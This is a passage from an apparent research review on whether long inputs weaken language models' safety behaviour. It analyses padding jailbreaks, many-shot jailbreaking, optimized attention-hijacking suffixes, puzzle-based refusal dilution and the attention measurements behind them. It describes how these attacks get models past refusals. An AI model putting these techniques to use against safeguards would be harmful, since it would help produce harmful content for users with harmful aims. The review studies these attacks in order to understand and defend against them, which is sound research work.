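Most users lengthen prompts with documents, not spaces. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts, so that software could score every answer against the database. Roig tested 26 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower at the longer length. Losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8 to 28.6 per cent, which Roig attributes to noise in a model that did badly at both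 lengths.

These losses have several causes. In this design, a longer input contains more documents of the same kind, which gives the model more plausible wrong places to look. Questions that require counting or adding across documents also become harder. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93 to 61 per cent on these questions, but only from 93 to 82 per cent on questions about a single document.

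Eleven models were also tested at 200,000 tokens, and the scores of some did not fall at the pace that dilution would suggest. In the formula for a single cue, going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the log-odds by 1.39, and going on to 200,000 lowers them by only another 0.45. GLM 4.6 instead lost 7 points on the first step and 48 on the second. A threshold somewhere in the model could turn a small loss of attention into a drop this large, but a lack of training at the longest lengths could also explain it.

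Some questions in Roig's test ask about people or things that appear in none of the documents. The right response is to decline to answer, which is close to a safety behaviour. Most models did not start inventing answers sooner than they lost accuracy on the other questions, as we would expect if caution faded faster than ability. Fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but the median rise was only about 2.7 points, compared with a median accuracy loss of 10.4 points. This pattern can't be relied on for every model, since GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7 per cent of such questions at 32,000 tokens and 72 per cent at 200,000. Declining to invent a fact is also different from refusing a harmful request, and a model could stop doing one while still doing the other.

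### Secure code among unrelated technical text

*Security Knowledge Dilution in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, is more directly related to safety because it measures security features, which programmers can easily leave out without breaking a program. GPT-4 carried out 400 programming tasks after different amounts of irrelevant technical text. With 40,000 tokens of this text, as long as the server logs in the engineer's example, the model implemented 47 per cent fewer security features than with none.

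The dilution hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the technical text could also have distracted the model by drawing it towards other programming concerns. Telling these explanations apart would require a test with neutral filler of equal length. The model also learned this security practice largely in training, whereas a safety cue appears in the input. The 47 per cent figure would show a special weakness in security only if the same programs had kept more of their ordinary functions.

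### How far the weakness has shrunk

The strongest models have improved very quickly at finding things in long inputs. In MRCR, a common test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight requests and 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 per cent, according to CodingFleet, a website that compared models in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September 2026, reports 96.3 per cent on the same test, and 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, comments that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts.

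Not every developer has made steady progress. CodingFleet reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2 per cent.

Models still do worse on longer inputs when a task requires more than finding a passage. In GraphWalks, a model reads a network written out as a long list of connections and must find the points that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, a drop of about 12 points. The older Opus 4.8 dropped about 18 points, from 85.9 to 68.1. Models from 2023 could not have read inputs of either length.

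High scores on artificial tests may also overstate how well a model handles long inputs. MSA-4B is a 4-billion-parameter model built for very long inputs, and its developers reported near-perfect results on a test of finding planted facts. When Gollapudi and colleagues, whose own search model's performance collapsed at a million tokens, tested MSA-4B on web-search queries, its accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with 500 documents to 16.0 per cent with 10,000.

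For safety, the larger gap in these tests is that their questions indicate what the model should look for. A question about the eighth request directs the model's attention back to that request. When the engineer's agent is about to delete a folder, nobody asks whether it remembers a condition about deleting folders. A model could score 100 per cent on MRCR and still fail to recall a rule that the latest text doesn't mention.

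### When a loss of ability is not a loss of safety

The evidence from ordinary tasks is much stronger for distraction than for dilution. Shi et al. and Lee et al. changed what the added text was about and saw large differences in performance. Direct evidence for dilution comes mainly from measurements of attention shares in document search, with some support from Du et al.'s experiment, which put spaces in front of the facts. Position and distance also harm performance independently.

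Suppose padding lowers a model's accuracy on harmless questions from 90 to 70 per cent and its refusal rate on harmful ones from 95 to 74 per cent. Both rates have fallen to about 78 per cent of their earlier values. The operator has reason to worry, but would need a model that handles long inputs better rather than a specific fix for refusals. If the refusal rate had instead fallen to 30 per cent, a general weakness on long inputs could not explain the drop.

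A fair comparison gives the model a safety rule and a harmless instruction of the same length, in the same position and with the same amount of irrelevant text. For example, an engineer could tell her agent to check with her before deleting files, and then to write its final report in French. If the agent reads 40,000 tokens of logs, deletes a folder without checking and writes the report in English, it has stopped following its instructions in general. If it deletes the folder without checking but still writes in French, length alone does not explain why the safety rule failed.

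## Does harmless padding make models comply with harmful requests?

Harmless padding makes some models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other models hardly change, and a few refuse more often. The effect also depends on what the padding is about and on whether it comes before or after the request. Neither should matter if dilution were the only cause.

### Padding on the same topic as the request

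Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested 80 harmful requests with and without padding. The padding was educational text, written by a language model, that covered the subject of each request but didn't answer it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 23.7 per cent without padding and 58.8 per cent with it. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, it rose from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent. On Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 23 to 29 per cent, a difference of about five requests, which could be chance.

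When Shah and colleagues padded the requests to Llama with unrelated web-page code, the effect was much smaller, which is evidence against simple dilution. They suggest that the model largely ignores unrelated text but attends to text on the same topic, which leaves less attention for the request. That would be distraction, though they did not measure attention. The same-topic passages may also have made each request look like an ordinary question about a textbook, which chat models learn to answer.

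A second test found less difference between related and unrelated text, at least in Llama models. For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 risky instructions and paired each with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. They presented each of 400 of these instructions alone, with random words, with documents about a different safety issue, and with its own documents. GPT-4o models were clearly less safe with the instruction's own documents than with either kind of unrelated text. In Llama-3.1 models, all three kinds of text had similar effects.

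The Llama result is what we would expect from dilution, but it is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of web-page code on Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that models see a lot of web-page code in training and may have learned to ignore it, whereas a string of random words is unfamiliar. The requests also differed. Many LongSafety instructions ask for a summary or a rewrite, so a model given random words has no suitable document to work from.

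### Whether the request comes first or last

In their main test, Shah and colleagues put the harmful request before the padding. They then kept the padding at 20,000 tokens and moved the request from the beginning toward the end. Llama refused more often and carried out fewer requests as the request moved later. A GPT-4o agent that operates a web browser also carried out more harmful tasks when the task came before the rest of the prompt.

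Dilution alone can't explain this, just as it couldn't explain the effect of position on question answering. Distance might, as in Du and colleagues' experiment with blocked padding, because a request at the beginning is 20,000 tokens away from where the model starts to answer. Shah and colleagues also suggest that models learn to refuse mostly from examples where the refusal immediately follows the request. If so, the weakness comes from a gap in the training data, and developers could fill it by training on longer inputs.

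Qwen's results were less regular. It refused least often when the request was in the middle of the padding, but it also carried out the fewest requests there. It had apparently lost track of the request, so its failure to refuse did no harm. When the request was at the beginning, the model picked up enough of it to answer.

As padding grew, Mistral-7B refused less often, but its attack success rate, which counts completed requests, fell slightly from 58 to 54.5 per cent. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that padding made the model more dangerous.

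### Learning from bad examples

Before these studies of harmless padding, researchers had found that long inputs full of harmful examples could overcome safety training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*) filled the input with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the real request. The attack failed on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 dialogues but worked consistently with 256. Its success was still rising when inputs reached about 70,000 tokens.

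The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

$$-\text{average of } \log P(\text{harmful reply after } n \text{ examples}) = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left-hand side is zero when the harmful reply is certain, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. $C$ measures the model's initial resistance, $\alpha$ measures how fast that resistance falls as examples are added, and $K$ measures any resistance that remains however many examples there are. An attack that almost always fails with a few examples can often succeed with a few hundred. For example, if $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0, the right-hand side is 8 after one example, which gives a harmful reply a probability of about 0.03 per cent. After 16 examples it is 2, or about 14 per cent, and after 256 it is 0.5, or about 61 per cent.

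Anil and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. In support, they found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned from fewer examples.

A smooth curve isn't enough to tell learning from dilution, because every added example also makes the input longer. Changing the topics of the examples gives better evidence. The attack failed when the request was about deception and all the examples were about discrimination, but it worked as well as usual when the examples came from every harmful category except deception. So a long run of harmful dialogues overcame Claude 2.0's safety training only when the dialogues were varied, which makes sense if the model was inferring a general rule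 from them.

Short warnings were also effective. With 205 examples in the input, the attack succeeded on 61 per cent of deception requests. Adding a warning before and after the prompt cut this to 2 per cent. The warnings were a very small part of the input, so they should have made little difference if influence depended only on their share of the text. However, the second warning had the advantage of being close to where the model began its answer.

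Safety training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. In the example above, if $C$ doubled to 16, an attacker would need four times as many dialogues for the same probability of success. Training the model to resist attacks of up to ten dialogues had the same limitation. These results describe models from 2023, and some newer models resist the attack much better.

### Harmless examples and meaningless text

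Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reported that harmless dialogues were at least as effective as harmful ones at getting Llama models to comply with harmful requests. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, essays or meaningless Latin-like text, and ended each input with one of 50 harmful requests. Meaningless text was often more effective still on the Llama-3.1 models, but less effective on the Qwen models. If models learned to comply from harmful examples, harmless ones should be much less effective. Kim and colleagues conclude that input length matters more than content.

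Each input in their main tests began with a hostile instruction telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied, so these tests do not show that harmless text alone is enough to cause a jailbreak. With an ordinary, harmless instruction, even harmful dialogues rarely worked at lengths up to about 64,000 tokens, where the attack success rate was 10 per cent or less in all six main models. At about 128,000 tokens, the rate rose to 92 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 78 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, but was 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B and zero in the two smaller Llama models.

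These jumps came near the models' maximum input length, so they may reflect a general breakdown near that limit. GPT-4o judged the replies and was instructed to look at whether the model had rejected or accepted the request, so it may also have counted some confused replies as successes.

Attack success also rose and fell as the input grew. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B when it received the hostile instruction and harmful dialogues of about 250 tokens each.

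| Dialogues in the input | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 |
| 256 | 4 |
| 512 | 88 |

If padding worked by diluting the harmful request, attack success should rise steadily as dialogues are added. It fell after two dialogues, possibly because the padding diluted the hostile instruction, which stood at the beginning and made up less of the input with each added dialogue. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. The pattern was similar in Gemini 1.5 Pro with essays as padding. Success rose from 15.6 per cent without essays to 48.8 per cent with a small amount of essay text, then fell to 0.6 per cent at the longest length tested.

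They also tested Llama-3.1-8B before its chat training. Harmful dialogues worked well on that version, but harmless ones did not. Chat training made the model more resistant to harmful dialogues and less resistant to harmless ones. Both versions have the same architecture, so the weakness to harmless text can't be an unavoidable result of how attention works. Chat training must have created or at least exposed it.

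Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two kinds of example more cleanly. They gave models 8, 16 or 32 harmful dialogues, added different numbers of harmless ones before them, and measured how often the models complied with 1,404 harmful requests. They fitted the results to

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b + 1),$$

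where $P$ is the probability that the model complies, $N_h$ is the number of harmful dialogues and $N_b$ is the number of harmless ones. If length alone drove compliance, harmless dialogues should raise it, and $\beta_2$ should be positive.

The coefficient was negative for Llama-3.1-8B ($-0.18$) and for Google's Gemma-4-31B ($-0.20$). Based on these rounded values, a tenfold increase in $N_b + 1$ cut the odds of compliance by about 34 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma. There was no clear effect for OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became slightly more compliant, with odds about 8 per cent higher for the same increase, but it resisted examples of both kinds well.

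Dai and Patel use "dilution" to mean that harmless dialogues weaken the effect of harmful ones in Llama and Gemma. The extra text therefore weakens the attack, not the safety cue. Llama complied with 33.8 per cent of the harmful requests when it was given no example dialogues. With 64 dialogues, 16 of which showed an assistant complying with harmful requests, its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower.

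This is evidence against generalizing from the results with hostile instructions, since both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Harmless text may strengthen an attack, for example by separating the hostile instruction from the request, without being an effective attack on its own.

An early version of OLMo, which had learned only from example responses, complied with harmful requests more often as harmless dialogues accumulated. The effect disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. The early version may have learned to treat earlier helpful replies as a reason to help with any request.

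The order of the dialogues also mattered. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless dialogues, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came immediately before the request. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo.

### How safety changes with length

All 16 models that Lu and colleagues tested were safer when they received an instruction alone than when they also received documents. The size of the gap is misleading, however, because the test with documents was stricter. To pass it, a model had to answer safely both when the instruction came before the documents and when it came after them, while the test without documents required only one safe answer.

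The middle column below shows the rate that this stricter standard could produce by itself. Each figure is the short-test rate squared, which assumes that the documents had no effect and that the two answers succeeded or failed independently.

| Model | Safe with instruction alone (%) | Expected from the stricter standard alone (%) | Safe with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
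| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 52.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

The two answers to one instruction probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the middle column overstates the effect of the standard. Even so, much of the apparent loss in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral may come from the scoring, while the loss in Llama-3.1-8B is far too large for the scoring to explain.

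In a separate test, Lu and colleagues varied document length directly. They took 200 instructions whose documents were longer than 8,000 words and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little.

The steady decline in Llama fits dilution well, especially since the added paragraphs were less and less relevant. The plateau in the GPT-4o models fits less easily, because in the formula for a single cue, each doubling of the padding lowers the log-odds of the cue's weight by the same 0.69, whether the text grows from 500 words to 1,000 or from 4,000 to 8,000. The GPT-4o models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a relevant document than to its length.

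Newer models resist padding better when a request is openly harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed each of 100 harmful requests word for word in a longer text and followed it with a neutral instruction. They counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for some of their 15 models.

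| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Gemini 3 Flash is the only model with a large loss. The other models lost almost nothing on average, going from 97.6 per cent at 16,000 tokens to 97.4 per cent at 64,000. A newer model is not always safer, since Gemini 3 Flash did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

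The perfect scores may slightly overstate how well the models resist padding. The requests come from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023, and developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. If a model recognises a familiar request very strongly, that recognition would be hard to dilute, just as a token with a large lead would be. The commercial models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so we can't tell from these scores how the best models of late 2026 behave.

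### Agents that refuse less and also do less

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks that require several steps, with simulated tools such as a search engine. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding and gave the agents detailed instructions, so that planning a task would not be the main difficulty. With random tokens after the task, the four agents changed in different ways:

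- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and far fewer with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero.
- GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most padding it could handle.
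- DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points on harmless tasks. It completed slightly more of the harmful ones with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, but refused more often as it approached its maximum input length.

According to the paper's abstract, Grok's refusal rate fell to about 10 per cent, but according to the results section it halved, which would leave it at about 40 per cent. Grok refused less in either case, but it had also lost the ability to carry out even harmless tasks, so the drop in refusals did not make it more useful to somebody with harmful aims.

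GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals aren't a clear sign of safety either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model that no longer understands its task may apologise and stop, and a judge could easily mistake that for a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate was lower with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000, while its performance continued to decline.

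GPT-4.1-nano performed best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by encyclopaedia articles related to the task, random tokens, and finally descriptions of other tasks. On-topic text gave no advantage over fiction, whereas in the chatbot tests it was on-topic passages that made Llama comply. Padding after the task lowered performance more than padding before it. A chatbot may need only the gist of a distant request to answer it, but these agents had to follow a detailed list of steps, which they could lose track of more easily.

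An agent can also do part of a harmful task before refusing the rest. In some runs, the agent refused only after using a tool, for example to search for information. These late refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, especially in Grok. They count as safe in a refusal rate, although some of the harm may already have occurred.

### Verdicts on the first three predictions

The first prediction was that neutral padding makes models behave less safely. This fits the results for Llama models with random words in LongSafety, and perhaps for Grok with random tokens. It does not fit the results for GPT-5, which kept refusing, or GPT-4.1-nano, which refused more. It also does not explain why Llama and Gemma became safer as harmless dialogues accumulated, although dialogues are not strictly neutral, because they also show the model how an assistant behaves. The prediction is wrong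 as a general rule about jailbreaks, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form is still tenable, because padding does lower safety in some models.

None of these studies properly tested the second prediction, that a cue's share of the input matters more than total length. They lengthened the padding without lengthening the harmful request in proportion, so the request's share fell as total length grew. A proper test would lengthen both in proportion without making the request more explicit, because the model might refuse a more explicit request for that reason alone. Share cannot be the only factor, because moving a request within the same padding changed how often Llama complied.

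The third prediction, that safety falls faster than general ability, has better support in chatbots than in agents. When Gemini 3 Flash received 64,000 tokens, it fully carried out 45 of 100 harmful requests. It had to find each of those requests, understand it and write a usable answer, so a general weakness with long inputs can't explain why it complied. The same reasoning applies to Llama-3.1-8B, whose attack success rate more than doubled with on-topic padding.

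The agents' ability often fell at least as fast as their safety. Only the agent study measured harmless tasks under the same padding, which is close to the fair comparison between a safety rule and a harmless instruction. Grok could no longer do harmless tasks at lengths where it still refused some harmful ones, and GPT-4.1-nano lost half its score on harmless tasks while its refusals rose. The prediction therefore holds for some chatbots on requests that need a single answer, but the agent results provide no evidence that it extends to long tasks with many steps.

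## Do shifts in attention cause jailbreaks or only accompany them?

Padding experiments measure only a model's behaviour. These experiments can't show whether padding makes a model comply with a harmful request by reducing attention to the request or in some other way. Researchers who measure attention can collect three kinds of evidence, each stronger than the last. A correlation shows that attention to the request is lower when jailbreaks succeed. A prediction uses the amount of lost attention to distinguish successful attempts from similar ones that fail. An intervention changes attention directly, while the text stays the same, and tests whether behaviour changes. Only an intervention can show that lost attention causes jailbreaks, because the words of an attack could separately lower attention and cause compliance.

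### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues compared the attention that a harmful request receives with and without an attack's text around it. For each attention head, they added up the weights on the request's tokens at the point where the model is about to write its first word, and calculated an attention rate:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{weight on the request with the attack text}}{\text{weight on the request alone}}.$$

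A rate of 0.3 means that the head gives the request 30 per cent of the weight it gave before.

Hu and colleagues' main test used an attack that adds a string of 60 tokens, mostly gibberish, after the request and automatically improves the string over 2,000 steps. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the attack. The rate also fell in small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They call this decline attention slipping.

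The string was 60 tokens long throughout, so dilution can explain the first loss, from 1 to 0.8, but the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 must come from distraction by the string's content. The softmax formula gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose a head gave the request half its weight before the attack, and count the request and the rest of the prompt as one unit each. At a rate of 0.8, the request has 40 per cent of the weight, so the string counts as 0.5 units. At a rate of 0.3, the request has 15 per cent, so the string counts as about 4.7 units. The optimised tokens would then draw about nine times as much attention as the tokens they replaced. Matching that by length alone would take about 560 of the original tokens.

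Two other kinds of attack showed the same pattern. One surrounds the request with a misleading frame. The other, a short version of the attack that Anil and colleagues tested, puts eight harmful dialogues before the request. Hu and colleagues replaced different proportions of the attack text with the letter "x". The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

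These results are still correlations. Bringing back an attack's words brings back everything those words do, including any fictional scene they set up or any example of compliance they give. The same problem affects two existing defences that Hu and colleagues tested, which alter the input and were followed by both higher attention to the request and fewer successful attacks. (Their own defence, which sharpens attention weights, does act on attention directly.)

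Results for Llama-3.1-8B also show that attention slipping is not enough for a jailbreak. The model's attention slipped too, but in a separate test without any defence, the optimised strings succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The dilution hypothesis could explain this, because it predicts that attention falls before behaviour changes, and Llama may have started further above its threshold for refusing. But we would expect the same result if lost attention had nothing to do with refusal.

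Comparing successful and failed jailbreak attempts gives some evidence that attention patterns predict success. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, of 100 attempts, the 42 that succeeded tended to draw less attention to harmful words in the prompt than the failed ones, but more to harmful words in the model's own reasoning. Measuring attention to the prompt alone would make this shift look like a loss of attention to the harm.

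### Short strings that capture attention

Some of the best causal evidence comes from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif produced 1,200 strings for the small model Gemma2-2B, each optimised against a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 such requests. Most strings worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests they weren't optimised for, and the best worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

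A few fixed tokens between a user's message and a chat model's reply mark where the reply begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked these tokens from attending to the jailbreak string, without changing the text. Nearly all the attacks then failed. They also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the marker tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

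The strings therefore work through attention. It is less clear whether they work by taking attention away from the request, because a string can also cause a jailbreak through what it adds to the model's computation. Blocking the string removed that contribution, but it also returned attention weight to the request, because softmax redistributes a blocked token's weight among the remaining tokens.

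Another experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues comes closer to separating these effects. They took the connections from the user's message to the marker tokens, selected the 1 per cent with the most attention weight, and cut their contributions to a tenth. They made this cut after softmax had set the weights, so the request regained no weight at that step. Attack success still fell from 60 per cent to 9 per cent in Gemma2-2B, 16 per cent in a small Qwen model and 24 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by about two points at most. Reducing what the strings contributed seems to have been enough to weaken the attacks, although the request may have regained some weight in later layers as a result.

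To measure how far a string takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a score that combines attention weights with the value vectors they multiply. If $y$ is the total attention output of a layer at the last marker token, and $y_S$ is the part of it that comes from the string, the string's dominance is

$$\frac{y_S \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all parts of the input add up to 1. In some layers, an optimised string accounted for nearly all the output and the harmful request for almost none.

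Dominance also helps predict which strings are dangerous. Across 350 strings, dominance in one of the later-middle layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a string worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship when they looked only at attempts the model had refused, so the capture of attention can't be just a by-product of the model being about to comply.

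This mechanism may be specific to optimised strings. Their dominance was more than 1.5 times that of any other added text tested, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and a jailbreak written by hand. Ordinary jailbreaks may capture attention more weakly or work in some other way.

### Refusal dilution in long reasoning

Reasoning models are better for studying dilution, because they can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. Zhao and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27 per cent of them when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51 per cent when it reasoned as usual, and 80 per cent when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

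Researchers built an attack that has a model solve a long, harmless puzzle before it reaches the harmful request. The attack succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time on four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They attribute its success to refusal dilution, in which harmless tokens weaken the refusal signal.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this inside Qwen3-14B. They first checked that the model's refusal direction controls its behaviour. Erasing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 per cent, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 94 to 1 per cent. They then gave the model a puzzle together with a request, took 47,000 tokens of its reasoning about the puzzle, and cut out the middle to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens. For harmful requests, the refusal signal in the late layers was weaker the longer the reasoning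 was, but for harmless requests it hardly changed.

This is a good test of length because the prompt was the same in every version. But the researchers measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model began to reason about the request, so the signal could still have recovered. They also didn't measure here whether the model complied. And longer reasoning puts the request further away, which can do harm even without dilution, as Du and colleagues found when they blocked attention to padding.

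The attention measurement has a more basic problem. Zhao and colleagues compared the weight on the harmful words, $H$, with the weight on the words of the puzzle in the prompt, $P$:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} \alpha_i}{\sum_{i \in P} \alpha_i} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}}.$$

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about 17 per cent. The softmax denominator cancels out of the ratio, as the right-hand side shows, so if the added reasoning only diluted the prompt, both sums would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay the same. The fall must therefore come from a change in the scores. For example, after thousands of tokens about a puzzle, the model's queries may match the puzzle better than the request, which would be distraction.

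For the same reason, the ratio can't be evidence against dilution. The request's share of all attention may have fallen by much more than 17 per cent, and the ratio would not have shown it. Zhao and colleagues did map attention over the whole input for ten jailbreaks. As the model began its harmful answer, it gave most of its attention to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. We would expect this pattern from dilution, but they showed no comparable maps for refusals.

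They also picked out the 60 heads whose attention ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew longer, and disabled six at a time. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did, especially when the heads came from the earlier of the layers they examined. So these heads help produce the refusal signal, but the result doesn't show that long reasoning disabled them during the attack. The missing experiment is to restore these heads' attention during long reasoning and see whether the model refuses again.

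The attack's high success rates also can't be attributed to long reasoning. The attack disguises the harmful request as part of the puzzle, and a second model rewrites the prompt over several rounds in response to the target's answers. The disguise and the rewriting could each raise success even if long reasoning had no effect. A fair comparison would give the model the same finished prompts but limit it to brief reasoning.

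A rough version of this comparison is possible with GPT-5-mini, because OpenAI provides a setting for its reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 72 per cent of 50 requests at minimal effort, 76 per cent at low effort and 68 per cent at high effort. The differences are only two to four requests, so there is no clear trend. Zhao and colleagues note that the setting may not closely control how much the model writes, so this is weak evidence against dilution. It does show that the attack can work well even when the model is set to reason as little as possible.

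### Reasoning that strengthens refusal

Long reasoning doesn't always weaken refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning.

| Activations pushed away from refusal? | Reasoning the model answered from | Requests it complied with (%) |
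|---|---|---|
| No | Its original reasoning | 0 |
| Yes | Its original reasoning | 39 |
| Yes | None | 70 |
| Yes | New reasoning, written during the push | 94 |
| No | Reasoning saved from a pushed run | 48 |

The model resisted the push better with its original reasoning than with no reasoning. If reasoning weakened refusal just by adding tokens, removing it should have made the model safer, as it did with s1-32B. In the bottom row, reasoning saved from a pushed run made the model comply with nearly half the requests after the push had stopped, which shows that reasoning can also cause compliance on its own.

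This result is compatible with refusal dilution. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to harmless reasoning about a puzzle, whereas the DeepSeek model's original reasoning was about the request itself. In the examples that Yang and colleagues inspected, that reasoning stressed ethical objections, which adds safety cues to the input. If this explanation is right, the effect of reasoning depends on its content as well as its length.

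A single sentence of reasoning can determine whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open reasoning models write five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused.

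Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on its chain of thought. In one DeepSeek model, the outcome often depended on the opening sentence. For one request about a crime, the model refused in all 15 continuations when its reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime. When the reasoning opened as the model's own attempt to work out how someone might commit it, the model almost always complied. The two sentences were about equally long and mentioned the same crime, so dilution can't explain the difference. However, the researchers had chosen prompts for which the reasoning was decisive, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was determined more gradually.

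### Attention without influence

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. A head's output also depends on value vectors, so a token with a small weight can affect the answer and a token with a large weight may not.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, reports an extreme case in which high attention had no effect on the output. Ou asked models to write a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, and edited their activations to insert another, such as a quark. The models wrote about the inserted topic. In a version of the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, attention to the requested topic was two to three times as high as in an unedited run. When Ou removed all of that attention, the model still wrote about the inserted topic every time. Removing the same attention in an unedited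 run made the model lose the requested topic completely.

In a simpler task, some heads complete a sentence by attending to a name earlier in it and copying that name. After Ou's edit, these heads attended to the correct name at least as strongly as before but passed on the inserted one. Anyone who looked only at the attention weights would have concluded that the model was following its instructions.

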